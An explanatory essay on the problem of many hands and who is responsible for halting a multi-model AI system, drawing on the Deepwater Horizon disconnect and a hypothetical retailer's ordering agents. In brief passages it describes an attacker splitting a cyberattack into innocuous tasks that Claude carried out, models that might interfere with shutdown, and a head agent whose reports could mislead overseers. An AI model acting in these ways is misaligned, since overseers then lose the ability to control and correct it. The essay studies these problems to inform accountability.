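# The problem of many hands and who answers for stopping a multi-model AI system

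## The problem of many hands, and what it takes to stop an AI system

The problem of many hands is the difficulty of saying who is responsible for an outcome to which many people contributed in different ways. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named it in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), where he was writing about governments, and the Dutch scholar Mark Bovens later developed it for complex organisations generally in *The Quest for Responsibility*. Engineers now build AI systems from several models that pass work to one another, often models from different companies. The same problem arises with these systems, along with the more practical question of who has to stop a system that is doing harm and whether that person can. Some writers hold that nobody answers for stopping it, others that particular people still do, and others that the organisations behind the system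 should.

### The disconnect order on the Deepwater Horizon

On the evening of 20 April 2010, the crew of the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, was closing up BP's Macondo well when mud and gas shot up the pipe and the gas exploded. Eleven people died, and oil ran into the Gulf for 87 days. The rig had an emergency disconnect system designed to seal the well and detach the rig from it, cutting off the fuel to a fire.

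The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Explosion, Fire, Sinking* (2011) describes the exchange on the bridge. The subsea supervisor, who looked after the equipment on the seabed, came in and told the captain that he was disconnecting. The captain told him to calm down and said that they were not. BP's representative, standing at the panel, first said that the drill crew had the well shut, then told the supervisor to go ahead and hit the button. The supervisor hit it, and the panel lit up as if the sequence were running, but the signal never left the panel because there was no hydraulic power. About five minutes later the offshore installation manager, who was in charge of drilling operations, reached the bridge. The captain asked the manager for permission to disconnect, got it, and passed the order to the supervisor, who answered that he had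 already done it. A visiting executive of Transocean, the rig's owner, later testified that the captain had also asked him for permission, though he had no place in the chain of command, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Chaos described as BP hearings resume* (2010).

Transocean had given the rig two commanders. The installation manager was in charge while the rig was latched to a well, and the captain was in charge while it was moving and in any emergency. The captain therefore formally had command that night. But command was supposed to pass by a spoken handover, announced to the crew if possible, and no handover took place. The U.S. Coast Guard found that the captain did not know he had the authority to trigger the disconnect. According to the second volume of the joint federal investigation, Transocean's well-control manual also gave him no defined part in a disconnect. In a drilling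 emergency the drill crew would usually be better placed to judge whether to disconnect, but the investigators found no sign that anyone had tried to do so from the driller's panel.

The confusion over command may not have changed the outcome. The investigators could not tell whether the captain hesitated because of indecision, lack of training or the missing handover, and said only that the double command may have affected the decision. The button did nothing when the supervisor pressed it. The US Chemical Safety Board, CSB (2016), judged that the explosion had probably set off a separate automatic system for cutting the pipe and sealing the well, which also failed. A captain sure of his powers might have had no more success. Still, the captain did not know he had the written authority to act, and the supervisor pressed the button against the captain's word.

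### Thompson's problem and Bovens's

Thompson was thinking of government policies. So many officials contribute to what a government does that, in his words, it is "difficult even in principle to identify who is morally responsible for political ..." (quoted in Bovens 2005, *Public Accountability*). Even a complete record of every meeting and memo might not settle the question, because each contribution was small or the contributor did not know where it would lead. Thompson objected to the two usual solutions, blaming whoever is at the top or blaming everyone together. He argued for judging individuals by what they caused and how freely they acted.

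Thompson (2014) returned to the problem decades later in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, with the Deepwater Horizon disaster as one of his cases. He thought that many people around the well had both the knowledge and the authority to change the practices behind the disaster. He also conceded that, after everyone has received a fair share of the blame, the harm is still larger than the sum of those shares.

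Bovens looks at an organisation from outside, as a court, a parliament or a newspaper does. Such a body wants someone to explain what happened and cannot tell who did what. Papers cross many desks. New committee members take over rules they did not write, add some of their own and leave before the results come in, so that an organisation's conduct comes out of what Bovens calls "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". He sets out four models that the outside body can use to get past this:

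- Corporate: the organisation itself answers, as if it were one person.
- Hierarchical: the head answers for everybody below.
- Collective: any member may have to answer for the whole.
- Individual: each person answers for his or her own contribution.

In his book, Bovens favoured the individual model, provided that people get the chance to behave responsibly. If nobody has told a captain what his powers are, he does not obviously have that chance.

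Thompson and Bovens are concerned with slightly different things, which writers on the subject tend to blur. Bovens has complained that they use "accountability" for almost anything good about government, including responsibility. Responsibility concerns a person's relation to an outcome. Someone who caused the outcome, or failed to prevent it, may deserve praise or blame for it. Accountability, on Bovens's account, means having to explain one's conduct to other people who can ask questions, pass judgment and perhaps impose a penalty. Either can occur without the other. A minister who resigns over a clerk's mistake has been accountable without contributing to it, while a contractor whose bad work is never traced is responsible but never has to account for it. Thompson wants the people who must answer for an outcome to be the people who contributed to it.

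### Causing, preventing, identifying

"No one was responsible" can mean that no one person caused the outcome, that no one person could have prevented it, or that nobody can find out who did it. These situations often do not occur together.

Before the blowout, the rig's crew misread a pressure test on the well, which the investigators in the volume BSEE hosts attribute to a collective mistake by BP's and Transocean's people. No one of them caused the disaster alone, but a BP engineer on shore might have prevented it. The engineer told BP's supervisor on the rig that the two pressure readings could not both be right if the test was set up properly. The engineer had live data from the well and stayed in the office until ten that night, but let the work go on. The investigators listed this failure to follow up as a possible contributing cause.

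The philosophical paper *Being implicated* presents the reverse case in a thought experiment. An earthquake has pinned a man under a beam. Three passers-by, unaware of one another, hear him calling, and all three walk on because the weather is bad and the site is dirty. Two of them together could have lifted the beam, but one alone could neither have lifted it nor fetched help. It is clear who walked past, even though none of them could have saved the man alone.

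The rig is again the better example of the remaining case. An audit for BP seven months before the explosion, quoted by the U.S. Coast Guard, found that no single person on board could say which alarms the crew had overridden, or why. The chief electrician had heard from a colleague that one automatic power cut-off had been bypassed for five years. Someone had switched it off, perhaps alone and perhaps for a good reason, but by 2010 that person's name was lost.

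These problems need different remedies. A careful log would have recorded who bypassed the cut-off, but it would not have helped the man under the beam, who needed another person's help. Much of the engineering effort around AI agents goes into logs and traces, which help identify who did what. Whether anyone could have stopped the system is a separate question.

### A system with several models, and the people behind it

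Suppose an online retailer uses AI to restock its warehouse overnight. The retailer is the deployer, the organisation that puts the system to use. Its engineers have set up an orchestrator, a component that divides the night's work into tasks, assigns them to other components and restarts any that fail. The orchestrator calls a model from Provider A to read suppliers' messages and negotiate prices. A model from Provider B forecasts demand and writes the small programs that place orders. A third company sells a tool service, which rents out the machines that run the orchestrator and the ordering programs, and supplies the logins they use to send orders to suppliers. On a busy night, forty copies of the two models may be running.

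*LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in applications of large language models, divides the people behind an application into providers, integrators who build on the models, deployers and overseers, and holds that none of them fully sees its behaviour or risks. The retailer here is both integrator and deployer, which reduces the problem slightly. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, a study of the European Union's AI Act, argue that agents widen the gaps between what model suppliers, system builders and deployers know. In this case, Provider A has records of the haggling but doesn't know the stock levels. The tool company can count the orders but can't tell whether the retailer wants them.

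The same unevenness exists among the components. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) describes an orchestrator that has nominal authority but can see little of how the agents under it reach their results, while each agent controls its own task but lacks the wider context. The paper contrasts this with human organisations, where a chain of command eases the problem of many hands. That seems to overstate how much a chain of command helps, given what happened on the bridge of the Deepwater Horizon. The contrast also leaves out the retailer's managers, who have a chain of command and stand above the orchestrator.

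The harder cases are those in which components trigger one another. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports case studies in which people steered agents into endless loops that used up computing resources, and in which small errors grew into system-wide failures. The paper argues that responsibility spreads across owners, users and designers when one agent's output triggers the next agent's action. In the retailer's system, a misread message from a supplier could start such a loop. Provider A's model might report that an order has lapsed, Provider B's model would write a program to place it again, the supplier's automatic reply would look like another refusal, and the cycle would repeat.

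### What halting the whole involves

Stopping one component of this system is easy but achieves little, because another can take over its work and the orders continue. If an engineer stops the copy of the model that is writing the orders, the orchestrator registers a failed worker and starts another. If Provider A cuts off the retailer's account, the retailer's engineers may well have set the orchestrator to switch to Provider B, which is a sensible precaution because outages are common.

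Halting the whole system means ending all of its running work and keeping that work from restarting. Someone has to end every running instance, including the orchestrator, the model sessions, the ordering programs and anything a model started in the background that would carry on without the orchestrator. Someone has to block new launches, because a schedule or a queue of waiting tasks will otherwise start the next batch. Someone also has to revoke the credentials, which are the keys and logins that let components use the models, the machines and the suppliers' sites. A stray program without a login can keep computing, but it cannot buy anything. Some logins work until they expire, even after their owner has cancelled the key behind them, so revocation may not take full effect immediately. Someone has to switch off the automatic restarts too, both the orchestrator's own and those of the underlying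 platform, which may restart the orchestrator after what looks like a crash. An engineer who ends the instances before disabling the restarts may have to end them all again.

None of this undoes anything. Orders already with suppliers stay there until somebody cancels them.

Halting a system also causes problems of its own. When gas alarms went off on the Deepwater Horizon, shutting down the engines might have prevented or delayed the explosions in the engine rooms. But it would also have cut the power that held the rig in position over the well, and a drifting rig could have damaged its connection to the wellhead. The U.S. Coast Guard accepted that the crew had to weigh these risks against each other. A halt would do the retailer less harm, leaving half-finished purchases, some angry suppliers and gaps on the shelves, but someone must still have the authority to accept that harm.

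### The stopping gap

To halt the whole system, a party needs knowledge, authority, means and a duty to act. It must know that harm is under way and that a halt would end it. It must have a recognised right to order the halt and accept the consequences. It must have working controls that reach every part of the system. Stopping the system must also be its job, so that failing to do so would be its failure. We may call a situation in which no single party has all four a stopping gap.

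Thompson saw part of this in badly designed organisations, where the people who knew of a defect may have lacked the power to fix it, while those with the power may not have known. The Deepwater Horizon disaster shows why duty matters as well as knowledge and power. An officer on the bridge saw the gas alarms light up and could reach the engine shutdown controls, but she did not use them. She testified that she knew of no procedure requiring her to. The U.S. Coast Guard blamed unclear procedures and poor training.

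Now let the retailer's system start its loop of repeated orders at three in the morning.

Provider A has the knowledge. Its abuse monitoring picks up hundreds of nearly identical negotiations, and an analyst works out what is happening, but the contract lets Provider A suspend only its own model. The retailer's head of purchasing has the authority, but is asleep, and the overnight summary lists every task as complete. The tool company has the means. The retailer's control console has stopped responding under the load, so for now only the tool company can freeze the account, which would close every machine, refuse new ones and void the logins. To its staff, the traffic looks like a good customer having a busy night. Provider B has the duty, because the retailer bought monitoring together with the model, and the contract obliges Provider B to get the system halted if ordering runs out of control.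 Provider B's staff see only a series of requests for short, ordinary programs.

Each of the four parties is behaving reasonably, given what it can see and what it has agreed to. A stopping gap does not mean a halt is impossible, since the four could close it by talking to each other. But talking takes time, and they have to pass on the right fact. On the rig, the engine control room telephoned the bridge to ask what was happening. According to the volume BSEE hosts, the officer said there was a well-control situation and did not mention the gas around the engine rooms.

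The gap in the example is also avoidable. A night engineer at the retailer with a live feed of orders, standing permission to halt and a console that works under load would have all four elements. Much of the problem depends on whether anyone appointed such a person beforehand, which is harder to do between companies than within one. On automated cars, *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies* argues that where a loose network of developers has no clear hierarchy, it is difficult to settle in advance who has command responsibility, the responsibility of a superior for what happens under them.

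### Blame afterwards and the duty to stop

The events on the bridge took minutes, while the hearings ran for months and the Coast Guard's volume came out the following year. Blame can be settled that slowly, because an inquiry can divide it among several people and companies, revise it on new evidence, and find two people each at fault for the same omission. The duty to stop is useful only if a person holds it, and knows that they hold it, while the harm is still going on. With multi-model systems this duty is more urgent than blame, and theories of blame do not settle who holds it. *The Quest for Responsibility* puts all four of Bovens's models under "Passive Responsibility", meaning responsibility that others assign to a person after the event. In his later work, Thompson proposed naming overseers in advance, but he wanted them to watch the design of the organisation.

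Accountability affects whether people stop an AI system, because people who expect blame act differently. Bovens warns that harsh accountability can teach managers to avoid risks and shift responsibility to others. He cites an experiment by the psychologists Adelberg and Batson, whose subjects had to divide too little scholarship money among needy students. Subjects who knew they would have to justify their choices gave everyone about the same, and most of the students got too little to continue their studies. Those who expected no scrutiny picked the neediest students and gave them enough. Dividing scholarship money is very different from shutting down a purchasing system, so the experiment is suggestive at best. But suppose the retailer's night engineer would have to explain a mistaken halt to the head of purchasing the next morning, while nobody would ever ask about a halt that came too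 late. The safest choice for the engineer would be to wait, even with the knowledge, authority and means to stop the system.

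## The case that no one answers for stopping the whole system

The retailer could have appointed a night engineer with everything needed to halt the ordering, but some writers doubt that such an appointment does much to settle who is responsible. They think that when many people build a system out of learning machines, there may be nobody who can fairly answer for what the whole system does. Few of them discuss stopping, so anyone who applies their view to it has to build the argument from what they wrote about blame and control.

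### Nissenbaum's many hands and Matthias's gap

Helen Nissenbaum (1996) brought the problem of many hands into computing in *Accountability in a computerized society*. She listed it first among four barriers to accountability. The others were treating bugs as inevitable, blaming the computer, and owning software while refusing liability for it. One of her cases was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that killed and injured patients. Designers, engineers, programmers, writers and psychologists might all work on one program. Companies also assembled programs from modules, some borrowed from other producers, until no individual understood the whole. The retailer's system is like this, except that its borrowed modules stay with the companies that made them, which can change them or cut them off at any time.

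Nissenbaum thought people could lower the barriers, and she did not conclude that nobody answers. In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), she and three colleagues examined the same barriers in machine learning and again ended with ways to weaken them.

Andreas Matthias was more pessimistic in *The responsibility gap* (2004). An ordinary machine comes with a manual that specifies what it will do. An operator who follows the manual takes control of the machine and so becomes responsible for it. If the machine departs from the manual, the manufacturer is responsible. This arrangement doesn't work for learning machines, he argued, because their behavior depends on what they have learned since leaving the factory. In one of his examples, a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting for half an hour. The executive misses a meeting, and a good deal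 of money is lost. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, and no operator ordered it. Matthias used the term "responsibility gap" for cases where "nobody has enough control over the machine's actions" to take responsibility for them.

Nissenbaum's difficulty comes from having too many contributors, while Matthias's can arise with one programmer and one operator. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) finds both difficulties in teams of AI agents. Neither the developer nor the user who prompted an agent can predict what it will do. When several agents act together, it is also hard to trace which agent, or whose instruction, led to the result.

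Matthias's gap concerns particular acts of a machine, but someone who cannot predict a machine's next act may still be able to switch it off. A caretaker with a key could take the lift out of service without understanding its program. Matthias comes closer to the question of stopping when he notes that a software agent works out of its creator's sight, so the creator may learn of a fault too late to intervene. He adds that some machines are too fast, or have too much information, for a person to supervise. His later chapter *From coder to creator* relies heavily on this point. But halting a system doesn't require supervising its every decision, since a person can notice that there are four hundred orders without checking each one in real time.

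### The argument for multi-model systems

Put together and applied to halting, the argument has five steps:

1. Each component can behave as specified while the combination does harm.
2. Each component can obey a stop addressed to it while the orchestrator restarts it or routes the work round it.
3. Each human team sees and controls only its own part.
4. A model cannot answer for anything in the sense that sanctions presuppose.
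5. So no one is left who answers for halting the whole.

### Harm without a faulty part

The retailer's loop of repeated orders began with a misread message, so an investigator can identify a faulty part. The same loop can also start when no part is faulty. Suppose the retailer needs 200 cases of bottled water. Its engineers have instructed Provider A's model to report an order as lapsed if the supplier has not confirmed it within ten minutes, and Provider B's model to replace any lapsed order. The supplier's system accepts every order immediately but, as its terms of sale explain, sends all confirmations at 8 a.m. If the first order goes out at 3 a.m., the retailer will have placed thirty more by 8 a.m., for 6,000 cases of water it does not want. Every component has followed its specification. The harm comes from combining two timing rules that are each reasonable alone and were written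 by different companies.

In *Stop Reducing Responsibility in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems to Local Alignment*, Hu, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue that aligning each agent separately, so that it conforms to people's intentions and values, does not guarantee coherent behaviour from the group. For example, self-driving cars that receive the same warning to slow down because of road conditions may interpret it differently. Hu and colleagues also cite work in which adding more capable agents made a group perform worse. They rated one application in each of ten fields, including software development and financial trading, and found that none had safeguards against attack. Only one, a simulation of a society, had full support for both agreement among the agents and oversight of them. These ratings are the researchers' own judgments. They suggest that designers pay more attention to individual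 agents than to the whole system, but they don't show how often the whole system goes wrong.

Tech Policy Press' *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* describes a deliberate case that Anthropic reported in November 2025. A state-linked attacker broke a cyberattack into innocuous-looking tasks, and Anthropic's model Claude carried them out without the context that would have revealed their purpose. The tasks were harmful only in combination, but the attacker had planned that combination and was clearly responsible for it.

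Singhal (2026) argues in *The Conscience Fallacy* that the problem of many hands also arises within each component. A trained model's judgment comes from the people who produced its data, those who ranked its outputs and those who wrote its guiding principles. Others set the thresholds that determine which safeguards surround it. When the model refuses a request, no single contributor could have produced that refusal alone. So even Provider A's model, a single component of the retailer's system, is the work of many people. Singhal adds that copies of a model share its defects. The retailer therefore cannot rely on one copy to catch another's mistake, as it might rely on one buyer to catch a colleague's.

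All this makes blame harder to divide, but it adds little to the problem of stopping the system. A person who ranked answers for Provider A two years ago may have contributed slightly to tonight's orders, but nobody would expect that person to halt them.

### Obedient components in a system that keeps running

Suppose an engineer at the retailer notices the water orders at four in the morning and starts stopping the forty copies of the two models by hand. Each copy stops at once, but the orchestrator replaces it thirty seconds later, as it would a copy that had crashed. If the engineer stops one copy every five seconds, about six will be down at any moment and thirty-four will be working, no matter how long the engineer continues. Stopping the orchestrator would fail too, because the platform would restart it automatically, and cutting off Provider A would fail because the system would switch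 to Provider B.

Even if every component stops when told to, the engineer may have no way to stop the whole system. A stop command ends one running copy, but the restart rule keeps creating new copies that have never received the command. No component has disobeyed anyone, including the orchestrator, which is following its engineers' instruction to keep the work going. Usually, that is what they want it to do.

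Google DeepMind's safety framework, which Singhal quotes, covers misaligned models that might interfere with operators' ability to shut them down. But a developer could test each of the retailer's models and find no such interference, and the engineer still couldn't stop the orders by shutting down one copy at a time.

The retailer could fix most of this fairly easily. Its engineers could keep a shared record of whether the system is halted, and make the orchestrator and the platform check it before launching anything. This is harder across companies, because a provider's system for retrying failed jobs will not check the retailer's record unless someone arranges it. The example shows only that a system can be very hard to stop even when each of its parts follows instructions. How many real systems are like this is an empirical question, and the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of 2026 is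 a real case to compare with this invented one.

### What each team can see and reach

Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, give a reason to expect human control to weaken as systems gain layers. They use principal-agent theory, which studies what happens when one party (the principal) delegates work to another (the agent) that often knows more about it. A principal can at least try to watch a single AI agent, but may find the more distant subagents in a hierarchy harder to monitor or control directly. A human overseer may communicate only with the head agent, while the head agent and its subagents start all further exchanges among themselves. The overseer then depends on the head agent's account, which Gabison and Xian warn makes manipulation easier. Even without manipulation, the retailer's overnight summary would mislead the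 head of purchasing, because it lists every task as complete.

Their analysis only partly supports the view that no one answers. Much of it extrapolates from laboratory findings and hypothetical cases, and it concerns legal liability rather than moral responsibility. They also do not expect the law to leave victims with nobody to sue. Courts may hold each party liable for the full harm when they cannot separate the causes.

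The distance grows when the subagents belong to other companies. Srinivasan (2026) points out that OpenAI's Agents SDK and Google's Agent-to-Agent protocol already let developers build systems whose primary agent passes subtasks to agents from different companies. The Australian government commissioned a framework for such systems, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026).

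Adding a human check may not restore much control. In *The Responsibility Vacuum*, Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) consider software pipelines where agents write code, automated checks test some of its properties and a human reviewer gives formal approval. The reviewer has limited time and attention. As the agents produce more, the reviewer relies more on the automated checks and understands less of what they are approving, so adding more of these checks can make matters worse. The retailer's head of purchasing would be in the same position if asked to approve hundreds of orders by the end of the day. As a remedy, Romanchuk and Bondar propose making people responsible for a batch of changes, or for the whole system, instead of for each separate decision. That could work only if the reviewer's narrow view comes from how the organisation has divided the work, and the organisation can divide it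 differently.

SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) summarizes a framework from the journal *Digital Society* that describes a "responsibility cascade", in which moral responsibility gradually diminishes across the steps of an agent's workflow. On this view, the head of purchasing who approved the stock plan might bear some responsibility for the first order of water and hardly any for the thirtieth. This is plausible for blame over a particular order, but it fits the responsibility to stop the system less well. A person who controls the account through which all the orders pass can stop the thirtieth order as easily as the first, and by then has much better evidence that something is wrong.

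### Why the models cannot answer

If no person can answer for stopping the system, the models are the remaining candidates. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) uses the philosopher Sven Nyholm's conditions for an accountable AI: it would need autonomy, an appreciation of its reasons for acting, and the ability to defend or change its actions in response to principled criticism. The paper describes such systems as unlikely in the near future. Current models readily offer a defence of what they did and change course when a user objects, but whether they appreciate the reasons they give is disputed. The ability to offer an explanation therefore no longer distinguishes people from models as clearly as it once did.

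It is still hard to see what would count as a penalty for a model. The copy of Provider A's model that reported the first order as lapsed stopped running hours before anyone woke up. Provider A can retrain the model, but that is closer to a repair than to a punishment. Krook adds that the law does not grant an AI agent personhood or recognise intent in it.

Many specialists agree that agents cannot carry responsibility, but they conclude that people must therefore answer for what agents do. In September 2026, MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group asked a panel of experts whether governance that treats agents as autonomous decision makers will fail. According to SmarterArticles, 72 per cent of the 29 who responded agreed. One of them, the legal scholar Simon Chesterman, described the danger as "The model recommended, the agent acted, the human shrugged." He worries that talk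 of autonomous agents gives people an excuse. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* similarly argues that an AI often acts jointly with a group of humans, and looks to the humans for accountability.

A model may be able to carry out a halt even if it cannot answer for one. A simple component that counted identical orders and froze the account at the tenth would have stopped the water orders at half past four. If it had failed, the retailer would have wanted to know who installed it and whether anyone had tested it.

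### Whether it follows that no one answers

The claims about faultless components and obedient components are conceptual. They are claims that something can happen, so one coherent example is enough to prove them. The claim that each team sees and controls only its own part is empirical, and whether it is true depends on the logs, the contracts and who is on duty. The claim about models is mostly conceptual, since it depends on what answering for something involves, but it also assumes something about present models. Together these claims support the fairly modest conclusion that there can be systems nobody is in a position to halt during an incident.

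The conclusion that nobody answers follows only if nobody had a duty to arrange beforehand for stopping the system. A driver who neglects the brakes may be unable to stop at a junction, but still answers for the crash. Philosophers call this tracing, because it traces responsibility back from a moment when a person had no control to an earlier one when they did. The retailer's engineers wrote the ten-minute rule and could have read the supplier's terms. They also chose the restart settings, and could easily have added a shared halt record. Those who think that particular people still answer start from earlier choices like these.

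In a note to the lift example, Matthias allows that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts if the manual did not properly advertise their dangers. He adds that there may have been no safe alternative. That second point is less persuasive when applied to stopping a system, since a retailer can usually keep its learning models and still build a way to switch them off.

Several of the recent writers also stop short of saying that no one answers. Medsker and Virmani (2026) come close in *The accountability vacuum*. They blame the lack of a single actor who controls the whole causal chain, systems that act faster than people can intercept them, and existing laws and norms that do not fit. They write that a failure is "everyone's and no one's". Yet they also insist that humans defined the permissions, designed the training and authorised the deployment. Those who defined the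 permissions could presumably also have defined a way to withdraw them. Singhal holds that only people and institutions can be held to account, in proportion to "their knowledge, authority, and ability to intervene". Applied to a stopping gap, that formula reduces each party's share of accountability, but not every share to zero.

A defender of the argument might answer that a duty to arrange for stopping must belong to someone in particular, and that people who built separate parts never acquired it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, divide Matthias's gap into four, two of which matter here. In a culpability gap, nobody can fairly be blamed for a harm. In an active responsibility gap, people are not aware, able or motivated enough to meet their obligations to prevent harm. The captain of the Deepwater Horizon, who did not know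 his own powers, seems to have been in an active responsibility gap. But people can have an obligation that they fail to recognise or meet, so to conclude that no one answers, the defender has to show that there was no obligation at all.

Formally, someone usually does answer. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026) analyses terms of service for AI tools and finds that they treat an agent's behaviour as an extension of the user's intent, leaving the user responsible for the output however much the agent did alone. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) similarly argues that the orchestrating agent stands in for its designer's intentions and should shield the user from harm, but that the user has final responsibility for using the chain of services at all. On either account, the retailer would be responsible. By contrast, Rossini (2026),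 in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, sees essential gaps in legal liability, especially for model developers.

A defender can reply that naming a party in a contract is no use if that party cannot halt the system. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for the way blame falls on a human operator who had little control over an automated system. SmarterArticles connects this with interviews of 16 American workers in healthcare, finance and management. Some of them had to explain and defend decisions, such as refused loans, that an AI system had made and that they could not change. The sample was small and not chosen to be representative, but the interviews show that organisations can make people answer for decisions they do not control. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* proposes to improve on the contracts by recording who initiated an action,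 who approved the plan, who executed the change and who deployed it. These distinctions are useful, but the list does not include who was supposed to stop the work.

Better records would weaken the claim that each team sees only its own part. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) describes a scheme that monitors an agent during a multi-step web task. It sorts the agent's progress into states, estimates the risk of failure in each, and issues a warning when the risk is 0.34 or higher. It then uses the record to divide responsibility among the parties in the deployment chain, with a negligible share for the end user unless they authorised the action or were told of the risk. The example has only one agent, while the retailer's system involves forty copies and several companies. A warning also helps stop the system only if it reaches someone who can act on it. But if the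 retailer could have obtained records like these and chose not to, it has a weaker excuse for not knowing what was happening at four in the morning.

The further premise is most believable where nobody put the whole system together. Suppose the supplier replaces its batch confirmations with a sales agent. That agent finds a haulier's agent through an open protocol, and the haulier's agent books a warehouse through another. No one designed this combination or agreed to run it, so at no point should a particular team have arranged a way to stop all of it. The retailer's own system is different, because the retailer's engineers did put it together. Even among strangers, each company decided to connect its agent to the others, and may have had a duty to them to make sure it could disconnect that agent.

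## The case that particular people still answer

In a chain of agents run by different companies, somebody inside each company decided to connect its agent. Individualists about responsibility start from such decisions. They hold that when many people contribute, the responsible ones are harder to find but still exist. Dennis Thompson, who holds a moderate form of this view, argues in *Designing Responsibility* (2017) that investigators can pursue individuals much further than people usually think possible, provided they stop accepting the familiar excuses.

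### Thompson's two tests

On Thompson's account, a person is responsible for an outcome if they pass two tests. They pass the causal test if their act or omission was a cause of the outcome. They pass the volitional test if they could have done otherwise, which mostly means that they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. The causal test is pass or fail, but the volitional test allows for degrees, so someone who half knew what was happening may bear less responsibility than someone who knew.

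The usual test for a cause is whether the outcome would have happened without it. If the engineer who noticed the retailer's water orders at four in the morning had had a working control to freeze the account and left it alone, that omission would have been a cause, because a freeze would have stopped the orders. The ten-minute rule for lapsed orders and the supplier's habit of confirming everything at 8 a.m. would also have been causes. Thompson picks out the important causes by asking what we would normally expect of the person concerned. An oil executive may have contributed less to a blowout than the workers on the rig, but if the executive neglected a duty, that neglect can still count among the most important causes.

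Failures to stop something depend especially on this step. *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (Braham and van Hees, 2009) discusses a puzzle about a man who promises to water a neighbour's plant and forgets. The plant would have lived if he had watered it, but also if the Queen of England had. Similarly, anyone with a telephone could have rung the retailer's head of purchasing that night. The engineer differs because watching the orders was the engineer's job. So saying whose omission let the system run on already requires a judgment about who had a duty.

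### Three excuses

Thompson calls "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have" the excuse from alternative cause. The claim is often true in organisations, where one official can easily replace another. An engineer who let a run continue might say that anybody on the rota would have done the same, because the whole team was under pressure to finish. But if that excuses this engineer, it excuses everyone else on the rota too, and nobody is responsible for something that any of them could have prevented. Thompson therefore rejects the excuse and adjusts the causal test, so that an act still counts as a cause if it would have been necessary had no other sufficient act been present.

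Thompson's argument will not persuade someone who already believes that nobody answers, since that person accepts the conclusion Thompson finds unacceptable. Braham and van Hees offer a better reason to reject the excuse: the engineer could have avoided being one of the causes.

"I did not know" works as an excuse only if the ignorance was neither negligent nor deliberate, as it is when officials avoid learning things so that they can deny them later. Thompson does not excuse an executive for failing to foresee a subordinate's particular mistake if mistakes of that kind were probable, as they are when people have strong incentives to finish a job fast. The retailer's engineers may not have been able to predict a clash between a ten-minute rule and an 8 a.m. confirmation. But repeated orders and workers that restart themselves are ordinary faults in automated systems, and a competent engineer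 plans for them. Not having foreseen the water is therefore a poor excuse for having no way to stop the system.

The same excuse is much stronger for Provider B's staff and the tool company's staff. They saw nothing that looked wrong and, unless somebody had warned them, had little reason to look further. Thompson's test therefore lets us distinguish them from people with a weaker excuse, instead of concluding that no one answers.

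Officials who plead "I had no choice" usually mean that they did not choose the options in front of them. Thompson recalls Aristotle's sea captain, who in a storm must throw the cargo overboard or lose the ship. The captain still chooses, and we can judge the choice once we know what the alternatives were. Thompson adds that regulators may have had to let oil companies drill in deep water, but they could have insisted on safety spending to match the risk. A team leader who says that a halt would have wasted a week's work is in a similar position. Continuing and halting were both unattractive, but there may have been a third option, such as pausing only the programs that place orders or waking the person with the authority to accept the loss.

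### Saying exactly what happened

Part of the difficulty in finding who is responsible comes from describing the outcome too broadly. In Thompson's example, nobody in particular caused "the environmental harm from the Gulf oil spill". But if investigators ask who failed to take the usual precautions in drilling the well, they can begin to name people.

Several companies contributed to the retailer's 6,000 cases of unwanted water, but one engineer made the decision at four o'clock to let the run continue. In the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of 2026, the corresponding decision would be the one on 27 June not to stop a run. Focusing on a single decision, rather than the whole outcome, also limits what the person answers for. By four o'clock the system had placed six of the thirty surplus orders. A freeze then would have prevented the other twenty-four, or 4,800 cases. The engineer may answer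 for those but not for the 1,200 cases already on order.

This method is risky because the narrowest description of an outcome tends to assign responsibility to whoever was closest to the controls. Thompson partly guards against this by counting patterns of decisions and continuing practices as outcomes. If managers ran the system every night for six months with nobody on duty who could halt it, that practice is also an outcome, and different people answer for it.

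Vague descriptions make failures harder to fix, even when investigators do not want to blame anyone. In his earlier article, Thompson criticises the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 for deliberately naming no individuals. One of its chairs later said that a list of bad actors would have blown the commission apart. Its report used phrases such as "information was not shared", so a reader who wanted to redesign the offices involved could not tell which ones had failed. Engineers would face the same difficulty with an incident report stating only that a run "was not halted".

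### A freeze that needs two approvals

Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees, who work with game theory, think that writers have been too quick to announce cases in which no individual is responsible. In Braham and van Hees's analysis, a person is responsible for an outcome if three conditions hold:

1. The person's conduct came from an autonomous choice.
2. The conduct was a causal factor in the outcome.
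3. The person had a reasonable opportunity to do otherwise.

The test for the second condition comes from legal theory. An act is a causal factor if it is a necessary element of a set of actual conditions that together were sufficient for the outcome. Suppose three walkers lift a fallen tree trunk off an injured jogger when two could have managed it. The rescue would have happened without any one of them, so a simple test of whether each walker was needed would count none of them as a cause. But any two of the lifts were sufficient together, and within each pair both were necessary, so all three walkers helped to cause the rescue. The same is true of the three passers-by who left a man under a beam that two of them could have lifted. Any two departures were enough to leave him there, so each departure was a cause.

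The third condition depends on what Braham and van Hees call avoidance potential. An option's avoidance potential is the number of cases in which someone taking it would not be a cause of the outcome, counted across everything the other people might realistically do. A person who was a cause is responsible if some reasonable alternative had a higher avoidance potential than the option they took. In one of their examples, two snipers shoot the same victim at the same moment. The first could not have saved the victim, because the second would have fired regardless. But he could have avoided being one of the killers, which is enough to make him responsible.

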